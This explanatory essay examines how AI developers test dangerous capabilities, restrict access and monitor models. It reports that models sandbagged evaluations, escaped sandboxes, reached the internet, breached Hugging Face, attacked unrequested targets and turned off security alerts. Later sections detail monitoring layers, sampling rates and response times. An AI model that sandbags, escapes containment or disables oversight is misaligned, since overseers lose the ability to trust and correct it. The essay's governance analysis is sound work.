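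Irregular's result didn't have to change OpenAI's decision, because the safeguards' downsides were probably small compared with the possible loss. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. OpenAI also had a reason to trust low scores less. Apollo found that the model being assessed sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal that would explain this. If a model hides some of its ability, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of dangerous models may catch only 60%. In the invented example, that drop reduces the test's value to zero.

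Testing did settle whether OpenAI would apply its safeguards for AI self-improvement to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded from the model's scores on engineering tasks that it was below "High" in that category, and so didn't apply the safeguards. A test meant to rule out a capability is most useful when the model is still clearly below the threshold.

In all three releases, the developer had a safeguard ready and its tests couldn't rule out danger, so the rule supports what each company did. Outsiders can follow the companies' reasoning but can't check the calculation, because the companies explained their decisions in words rather than probabilities and supplied most of the information about costs themselves.

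### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic later had doubts about what these precautions had achieved. When it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Biology was its main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

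This was manageable for Anthropic's own releases. Anthropic applied the safeguards and reports that they were feasible at a reasonable cost. But the policy was also meant to help it persuade other companies and governments to act, using evidence that a model had reached an important threshold. Anthropic now admits that this mostly didn't happen, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

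The better test can be very useful to everyone else even if it is no use for the first developer's own decision. In the invented example, a rival with a similar model might put the chance of danger at only 5%, below the break-even chance of 11%, and so release its model without the filters. If the first developer adds filters as a precaution, the rival learns only that the first developer is worried, which gives it no reason to change its mind. But if the first developer ran the better test and published a positive result, the rival's estimate would rise to about 30%, and it should add the filters too.

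A developer should therefore consider other people's decisions before it drops a test. It can put the safeguards in place first and keep testing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It then has less reason of its own to pay for a study that could take months, but governments or several companies together could pay, since they would share the benefit.

The problem gets worse at higher thresholds, where safeguards are much more expensive. In a report on protecting model weights that Anthropic cites, RAND judged that the highest security level it defined, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. An expensive safeguard makes a clear test result more valuable, but it also strengthens the incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

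Anthropic responded by separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk. Williams and Freund doubt that a report could replace a pause as a warning. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but still justified the release, it would not cause the same reaction. Outsiders also learn little about how likely a company thinks the danger is when it adds safeguards that require it to give up little.

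### Which approach tells us more

The main argument for capability tests is that their results still apply when the safeguards fail. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, compares this to guarding more than one door. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer needs to know that the model will refuse such requests at the front door, which is the ordinary product, and that nobody can steal the weights through a back door and train the refusals away. Testing the model without its filters shows what a thief could do with it, which testing the filters can't show.

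Capability tests can also help a developer decide how strong its protection should be. The developer in the example uses the filter that costs 2 whatever the test result. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and uses the model without the filter. If the model is dangerous, the theft raises the expected loss from 10 to 100, so preventing it is worth 4.5 on average. Better security would cost 2. At a 30% chance of danger, the security is worth only 1.35, so the developer shouldn't buy it. If the better test flags the model, the chance rises to 77% and the security is worth about 3.5, so the developer should buy it.

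Real security can be very expensive. Painter describes start-ups with fewer than 30 employees that are close to the frontier of AI research. One person told him that a company of that size might have to stop its other work and move the whole team to security. Its managers would want good evidence that the model was dangerous before doing that.

Painter also sees a political advantage. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can accept the same policy, because the safeguards apply only if a test detects a dangerous ability. Anyone who thinks such abilities are far away should expect the policy to impose no burden. The precautions of 2025 and 2026 weaken this argument, because they impose burdens that someone who doubts the danger can object to.

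Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without knowing who is using it and where. For example, a phishing email may contain a request to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model could be certain to refuse every phishing email only if it refused to write any emails at all.

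Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology. The information terrorists need is already on the internet, and the hard part is obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most of the questions they would ask a model are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

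Narayanan and Kapoor don't support every indirect lever equally. A filter that checks one request at a time has much the same problem as the model, because a single request may not show what the user intends. They think it is easier to look back over an account's whole history, where an analyst may have hundreds of requests and perhaps evidence of an actual attack. They also make exceptions for some content, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

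Defenders of capability tests can answer that Narayanan and Kapoor need such tests too. The two researchers recommend testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They also assume that the laboratory work is harder than finding the information, and a capability test is a good way to check whether a model has changed that. The evidence from ChatGPT agent partly supports the defenders. The experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, but when SecureBio gave the product a computer-based task about obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control, the product partly succeeded. Results like this can show that a downstream defence needs strengthening before a criminal discovers the weakness.

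Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that we can't learn much about harm from a capability test alone. A model's ability to write a convincing phishing email hardly matters if scanners catch the link, and the test result is the same however good the scanners are. The result still applies if the model is stolen, as defenders of capability tests say, but estimating the risk also requires facts about attackers and defences. Saturated tests have also become a bigger problem since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

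Researchers predicted this in early 2025. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted a prediction by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a model can't do it while they are monitoring it closely, which would mean testing the safeguards. Painter made much the same point at about that time. Their prediction came true for biology at Anthropic and OpenAI within months, and for hacking at OpenAI a year later. But it was too broad, because OpenAI could still rule out "High" capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

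*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to the essay by arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes judgement. This is true, but it doesn't help a developer decide where to spend its two weeks, which depends on the threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for phishing, fraud and influence operations. Each step in these attacks looks innocent, and the attackers already have the basic skills. Defenders see enough attempts to improve their filters and scanners over time, which they can do because a single failure is rarely catastrophic.

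For biological weapons, capability tests have the better case. Attempts are so rare that counting them reveals little, and one success could kill thousands of people. Later defences, such as laboratory controls and preparation for epidemics, are mostly outside the developer's control. Cheap filters should still come first. The tests help the developer decide how well to guard the model's weights, whether to publish them, and when to warn a government that its defences are out of date.

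The evidence on AI hacking has changed as models have improved. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites work they contributed to, which found that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk. Two years later, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had "High" capability, and only new tests could have revealed that change. But the tests don't show how to protect the world's software. OpenAI expects these abilities to spread quickly to other models and says helping defenders will be centrally important in the medium term, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

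The essay's argument applies least to a model that acts against its own developer. The essay is mainly about misuse by people, where the central problem is that a model can't see a user's intentions. That problem doesn't arise when the model is the threat. Capability tests can at least show a developer when to stop relying on a model's weakness. Apollo gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may undermine safety arguments based mainly on inability. But Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, and didn't test whether the model could hide it from a realistic monitoring system. A developer has to test the model and the monitoring together to find that out.

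## Setting who gets access and what the model may do

The developer in the opening example could keep its model inside the company, give it to a few virology laboratories, open it to anyone who proves they work in one, or give it to everyone with filters on dangerous questions. The developer also has to decide what the model may do, such as run programs or browse the internet. Both choices affect which capability tests the developer needs. For example, it needs different evidence for a model that only 20 known laboratories can use than for one that anybody can download.

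### From internal use to released weights

The table lists the options from tightest to loosest.

| Who gets the model | Link in the chain of harm | Cost to legitimate users | Effect on capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff only | Lowers the chance of getting access | Nobody outside benefits | Tests of help for beginners can wait, but tests of what the model could do by itself can't |
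| Named partners | Lowers access and attempts | Everyone else waits | Tests should cover what an intruder could do with a partner's account |
| Verified users | Lowers access and attempts | Paperwork, delays and wrongful rejections | Help for skilled people matters more than help for beginners |
| Everyone, with filters | Lowers the chance of not being blocked | Refusals and interrupted work | Tests of help for beginners become necessary, partly to decide what to filter |
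| Everyone, with retraining | Raises the chances of not being blocked and of succeeding | Few restrictions, apart from checks on training data | Testers have to retrain the model themselves |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Raises every chance in the chain | No restrictions the developer can enforce | All tests matter most, and have to come before release |

Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it. It doesn't stop the model from causing trouble by itself, and staff may give it more freedom than a customer would. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff can connect internal models to Slack, the company's code, its infrastructure and more of the internet. OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring during internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass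 alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

Named partners are easier to supervise than the public, and they have contracts and reputations to lose. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. A preview can also reveal problems that the tests missed, though this one lasted only two weeks.

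Verification lets in many more people, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them want to do harm. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones would keep out 18 dangerous people and 499 honest ones, and let in two dangerous ones. Such a check may be worthwhile for a model that can break into operating systems, but probably not for one that offers little more help than a search engine.

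OpenAI verifies cybersecurity defenders through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for more advanced security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, that each version completed:

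- GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused. Daybreak Blue may help more with routine work such as reviewing code, which this test didn't cover. For the most dangerous work, which model a verified user gets matters more than whether the filters are on. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some hacking tasks, so it couldn't rely on the old model's results. It tested the new model separately and rated it "High" but not "Critical".

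With general access, the only safeguards most people encounter are filters and the model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives an example of how these can block legitimate work. A defender asks for a demonstration of a published security flaw to check that a repair works. By default, GPT-5.5 blocks or refuses the request, and the blocking message refers the user to the verified-access programme. A criminal could send the same request, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish between them.

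If a developer lets customers retrain the model on its servers, customers may use this to remove the model's refusals or teach it a skill it lacked. The developer still holds the weights, so it can inspect the training data, test the retrained version and withdraw it. If the developer forbids retraining, a hospital that wants medical notes written in its own style has to rely on instructions in the prompt, which may work less well.

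### Tools, permissions and internet access

The same user can do more or less harm depending on what the model is connected to. A model without tools can only give advice, which someone has to carry out. A model that can run code can try an attack, read the error message and try again, which made a large difference in the buffer-overflow tests. With internet access, it can reach real targets. These settings mainly affect the chance of success, but they can also limit the size of the harm.

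Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage appointments, and an attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions. An agent with an administrator's password could lock the patient records, while one that can only edit the calendar could ruin a day's appointments. Limiting the agent's access makes the attack much less damaging, though no less likely to fool the agent.

OpenAI lists four things a developer can limit: internet and other tools, credentials, system resources such as files, and persistence, the model's ability to keep something running or stored between tasks. Such limits reduce the need for some tests. If an agent can't reach the internet, the developer has less reason to test whether it could rent servers or open accounts, but more reason to test whether it could break out. OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past simpler, weaker versions of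 the controls. If the model can't defeat the weaker controls, the developer has some margin before the real ones fail.

Restrictions can take up a lot of users' time. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approvals take three hours and 20 minutes. If only the 5% of actions that need elevated permissions require approval, they take ten minutes. Asking for fewer approvals may also be safer, because someone who has to approve 400 actions will probably stop reading them. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to replace full access with an automatic review of actions that need elevated permissions. It also advises them to work in a sandbox with no access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to specify which systems the agent may touch.

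A developer controls which tools a model can use only in its own products. A customer who builds software around the model can connect it to almost anything, and a patient attacker can copy commands from a chat window and run them by hand. Testers should therefore give the model tools unless the developer can keep attackers from adding them.

### One Anthropic model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. A developer can do this when some customers need a dangerous ability and most don't. This avoids training a weaker model for the majority, and one set of capability tests, run without safeguards, covers both products. The developer still has to evaluate each product's safeguards separately.

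The July incidents are therefore relevant to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Someone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would probably find a model much like the Mythos 5 that AISI tested without filters. But AISI's result doesn't show how often a Fable customer would see such behaviour with the safeguards on.

Splitting the product also doesn't reduce the harm from theft, because both products use the same weights. Anthropic therefore has to protect the weights according to what the model can do without safeguards, even if nearly all its customers use the more restricted product.

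Access to Anthropic's models that summer also depended on the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier they depended on.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had finished testing the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" capability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

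OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

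The expert-led tests are the more important evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. But the threshold also requires a model to find such flaws in "many" critical systems, and the public account describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI still had to judge whether success on those two would carry over to other systems.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals and filters. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore let through about a fifth as many of these requests as Sol, before counting the separate filters. Accounts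 that OpenAI considers riskier face broader refusals.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the flagged action and continue. If a company has connected its own software to the model, the task stops without that option, so the company could lose a whole night's work to a false alarm.

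OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't specify safeguards for a "Critical" model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it released Astra before publishing a new version. *Path to Astra* sets out what Astra's safeguards must achieve against malicious users and unauthorised actions, and OpenAI argues that they reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI wrote that standard for a model it was already preparing to release, which makes it less convincing than one set in advance.

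Evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's September simulation, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill. The two tests also involved different situations, and OpenAI has since added to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A developer shouldn't give a model broad permissions based on one such test.

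OpenAI has since widened access to its strongest hacking abilities. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates "Critical", to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved customers in that tier would get it over the following weeks. Also on 5 November, OpenAI opened the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to every Daybreak Red customer, about three months after launching it.

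GPT-6 Cyber's results show why both defenders and criminals would want it. According to CNA, the model helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, which many criminal groups could afford.

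### When a new setting undoes an old assessment

An assessment of a model assumes certain users, tools and safeguards, so OpenAI's framework can require a new one when these change, even if the model's weights stay the same. Its examples are letting users retrain the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

In the invented example from the first section, the filters missed one attempt in five, and attackers completed 0.1 attacks a year. Suppose the developer now lets users retrain the model. Attackers train away its refusals, so four attempts in five get through, and they teach it enough about the task to double their chance of success. They now complete 0.8 attacks a year. At $1 billion per attack, expected annual harm rises from $100 million to $800 million. The old capability test, even if it was accurate, measured a model that users couldn't retrain.

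Some changes require less new work. If the developer removes a filter, it needs to reassess the safeguards, but a capability test run without filters still applies. The same is true if the developer gives the model a tool that it already had during the test. Retraining usually affects both the capability report and the safeguards report.

Rules based on the computing power used in training can miss such changes. De Mooy points out that retraining takes little computing power but can change what a model can do, so a model can become more dangerous without crossing a legal threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. She recommends checking for significant changes after training and considering how a company releases the model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's newer policy similarly requires the company to revise its model reports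 if later training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The company must also consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

Astra's settings changed within weeks. On 29 September, OpenAI extended the system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent has more chances to encounter a malicious message or make a mistake than a chatbot that waits for questions, even if the two are equally capable.

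Small changes in what a model may do are harder to catch than large ones. A developer may add file uploads in one month, web browsing in the next and stored passwords in the third, and decide each time that the change is too minor for a new assessment. Together, the three changes turn a chatbot into an agent that can act on other people's computers. The developer should compare each proposed setting with the one in force at the last full assessment, rather than with last month's.

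### Releasing the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring. The developer can't ban a dangerous user, fix a newly discovered jailbreak or take the model back.

When a developer releases a model's weights, only the protections built into the weights go with them. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* divides protective measures into limits on capability, behavioral training, detection and intervention, access control, and support from the wider ecosystem. Once users download the weights, the developer can no longer detect misuse or control access. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Limits on capability may last longer. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but it has to test whether attackers can teach the model what was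 left out.

Capability tests before release therefore matter more when the weights will be released than for any other option. Testers need to elicit the model's capabilities as strongly as they can, including by retraining it, and to leave a larger safety margin. A promise to test again in six months helps little once the weights are out, because a bad result would come too late to withdraw the model.

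A developer that is unsure whether a model's weights are safe to release can offer the model through its own service first and release the weights later. Until then, it can add safeguards as it sees how people use the model and how techniques for eliciting its abilities improve. But six months with little harm doesn't show that the weights are safe to release, because filters and bans may have limited the harm.

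These risks have to be weighed against the benefits of release. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company, and customers can keep running it if the supplier closes. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models shows why the last benefit matters. For a model well below every capability threshold, these benefits may easily justify release. The case for release is much weaker if testers can rule out danger only by relying on safeguards that a user can remove.

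### Whether restricted access is worth it

Vetting people doesn't make them careful. An honest security researcher may give an agent too many permissions, or a criminal may steal the researcher's account. If each approved organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100. With 1,000, it is almost certain, and the developer should expect about ten cases a year.

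OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, which makes stolen passwords less useful. But OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme in which approved partners build the models into their own security products and client work, so access can extend well beyond the people OpenAI has checked. A developer should therefore assume that someone will eventually misuse even the restricted version, and test how much harm one misused account could do.

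Selection can also be unfair. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under the US government's informal review of frontier models, with no published criteria for choosing them. She fears that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. She accepts review before release in principle, but wants published criteria, fixed time limits, written reasons and a right of appeal.

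Some secrecy is justified, because detailed rules could help an attacker pass as a legitimate user. That is a reason to keep fraud detection methods secret, but it doesn't explain why applicants can't know which kinds of organisation qualify. A small hospital that can't get access may also be more exposed than a bank that can.

The third problem is that restrictions on one company's model are much less useful once attackers have an equally good alternative. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. Their complaint is strongest for tasks that open models can already do, because refusing to help defenders with those tasks protects hardly anyone.

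For abilities that open models still lack, the value of a restriction depends on how far behind they are. OpenAI's first model with "High" hacking capability came in February 2026, and OpenAI confirmed its first "Critical" one, Astra, about seven months later, in September. An open model would match Astra in about December 2026 if open models were three months behind, April 2027 if they were seven months behind, and September 2027 if they were twelve. A lag measured on general benchmarks could be misleading here, because a rival may be closer in mathematics than in hacking, or the reverse.

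Even a short delay before attackers get a similar model can help if defenders use the time. Suppose a restricted model finds 600 serious flaws and maintainers can repair 100 a month. They need six months to repair them all, so if attackers get a similar model after three months, 300 flaws will remain. Computers also stay vulnerable until their owners install the repairs. If the developer restricts the model so tightly that few defenders can use it, they lose much of the benefit of the delay.

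Extra time helps less in biology, because nobody can patch the human body against every possible pathogen the way a maintainer patches software. Governments can still use the time to improve checks on orders of genetic material or prepare for epidemics, but these measures may take years.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. To judge the effect on overall risk, OpenAI would need to test the rival's model as thoroughly as its own, since a high score on a public benchmark wouldn't show that attackers already had the same ability.

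## What monitoring prevents and what it reveals

A verified customer can still misuse a model, and an agent with few permissions can still do damage with the ones it has. Developers therefore keep monitoring after they grant access, to catch users who want help with something harmful and models that take actions nobody asked for. Both kinds of monitoring use some of the same software, but who should receive an alert depends partly on whether the user or the model is suspected.

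### Watching users

Developers look for misuse in requests, answers and an account's behavior over time. Having a large model read every exchange would be slow and expensive. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind start with a probe, a small program that detects suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model checks the exchange only if the probe flags it. Anthropic checks requests together with answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind checks only requests and looks for hacking, which is the harder problem. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the company tried.

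Monitoring can prevent harm if it checks an answer before the user sees it, because it then works as a filter. Slower monitoring can only limit what happens next. Suppose an analyst reads a month of a customer's questions about growing a bacterium, recognises a plan and closes the account. The customer still has the answers, but there may be time to tell the police because laboratory work takes weeks or months. With faster crimes, the review may come too late, since a fraudster who asked for help with deceptive emails may have sent them the same afternoon.

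Blockport reports that under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, employees and users, as well as software, can flag a possible incident, which the company then investigates and, where necessary, reports to outsiders.

### Watching the model

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) is the most detailed published account of how a developer monitors its own models. It describes four layers, and NDTV Profit summarises what each one does.

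| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigative agent |
| Investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task | It can alert staff, or pass sensitive cases on |
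| Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | It decides whether to alert a person |

The most sensitive work, including frontier training runs with reinforcement learning, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

The random 5% sample is there to find blind spots in the probes. If the probes miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, the reviewer has a one in 20 chance of seeing any single case, a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 cases, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 60. The sample can therefore reveal a common failure, but it will probably miss one that happens only once.

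In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. By October, according to NDTV Profit, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and some critical alerts could pause the work automatically.

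OpenAI added a central off switch in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job now has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with a service called Control Room whether the job may continue. After a decision to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

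OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run models on the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were a quarter, the total would rise by 5%.

### What staff can stop in time

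Monitoring prevents harm only if it covers the activity, detects the problem and leads to a fast enough response:

**Share of incidents stopped = share monitored × share of those detected × share of those stopped before the harm**

Suppose a developer monitors 80% of its agents' work, detects 90% of the incidents in it, and stops half of those in time. It then stops 36% of all incidents in time. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 40%, while stopping 90% of detected incidents in time would raise it to 65%, so the developer should improve its response first.

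If any of the three shares is zero, monitoring stops nothing. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in tests that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover, although OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) concludes that the company's product safeguards would have detected the behaviour.

OpenAI's August target measures time from when the system surfaces the activity, which may be later than the activity itself. Suppose the reviewer checks an agent every 30 minutes, an alert takes 15 minutes to reach staff, and they use their full 30 minutes to decide. The agent could act for about 75 minutes before anyone stopped it. That response would be fast enough against an attack that takes a day, but not against an agent that deletes a hospital's patient records in two minutes. An automatic pause would remove most of the last 45 minutes, but the agent could still act until the next check.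 To prevent harm that quick, the developer has to limit the agent's permissions or check each risky action before it happens.

OpenAI mostly checks training runs afterwards, so training doesn't have to wait for every investigation. It also leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags misbehaviour, because a penalty could teach the model to hide what it is doing. This keeps monitoring informative, but OpenAI has to correct the behaviour in some other way.

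### A replay and a live incident

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in. That seems plausible, because even if they had left the alert unread for 14 hours overnight, they would still have had about 16 hours before the breach.

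These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, notes that the company has published no independent validation of the replay. Catching a known incident in a replay is also weaker evidence than catching a new one. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong when it expanded the system, so good performance on those records doesn't show how well it would detect a different attack. The replay doesn't measure false alarms either, since a monitor that flagged every session would also have caught the incident. It also didn't test whether staff would read an alert, believe it and stop an expensive piece of work.

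The system faced a new incident on 20 September 2026, a date given by IT之家. In this escape, described in the first section, a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (2026), the model contacted an outside chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes, and staff began their review three minutes later.

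This is better evidence, although the figures again come from OpenAI. The system caught something its designers had not chosen as a test, and a person responded while the run was still going. But a single case can't show how many similar incidents the system missed. The model also had up to 15 minutes of access before the alert, which could have been enough for serious harm if it had found something to attack.

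The alert had a much larger effect on what OpenAI did next. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen security, and resumed on 1 October.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which may provide outside evidence about that monitoring.

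### What silence proves

Most sessions produce no alert, and a developer may want to treat that silence as evidence that its model is safe. How much it proves depends on the number of sessions. If incidents happen independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

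**With no incidents in *n* independent sessions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n***

A million sessions without an incident give an upper bound of 3 per million on the incident rate. The true rate could be zero, but a rate of 3 per million would still produce no incidents in a million sessions about one time in 20. If customers run 50 million sessions a month, the evidence is compatible with as many as 150 incidents a month. That might be acceptable for an agent that sometimes sends an email to the wrong colleague, but it would be far too many if each incident shut down a hospital.

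The rule holds only if the monitor catches every incident. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6 per million. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the product of the number of monitored sessions and the share of incidents the monitor detects. The developer can't infer that share from an absence of alerts, because a monitor that has stopped working doesn't produce alerts either. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which an agent turned off security alerts because it misread a user's instruction about sending messages. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports a concern among researchers that more capable models may also be harder to monitor. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore be too high for its successor.

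Unmonitored sessions don't count toward *n*. If the developer monitors 400,000 of its million sessions, the bound is 7.5 per million. That bound can't be extended to the other 600,000 sessions without a reason to think they involve similar work.

Sessions also have to be independent. Suppose the million sessions are really 10,000 groups of 100, and the sessions in each group have the same instructions and tools, so either all of them go wrong or none do. The developer then has only 10,000 independent observations, and the bound on the share of groups that go wrong is 300 per million. Agents that communicate create the same problem, since one agent's discovery can change what all the others do.

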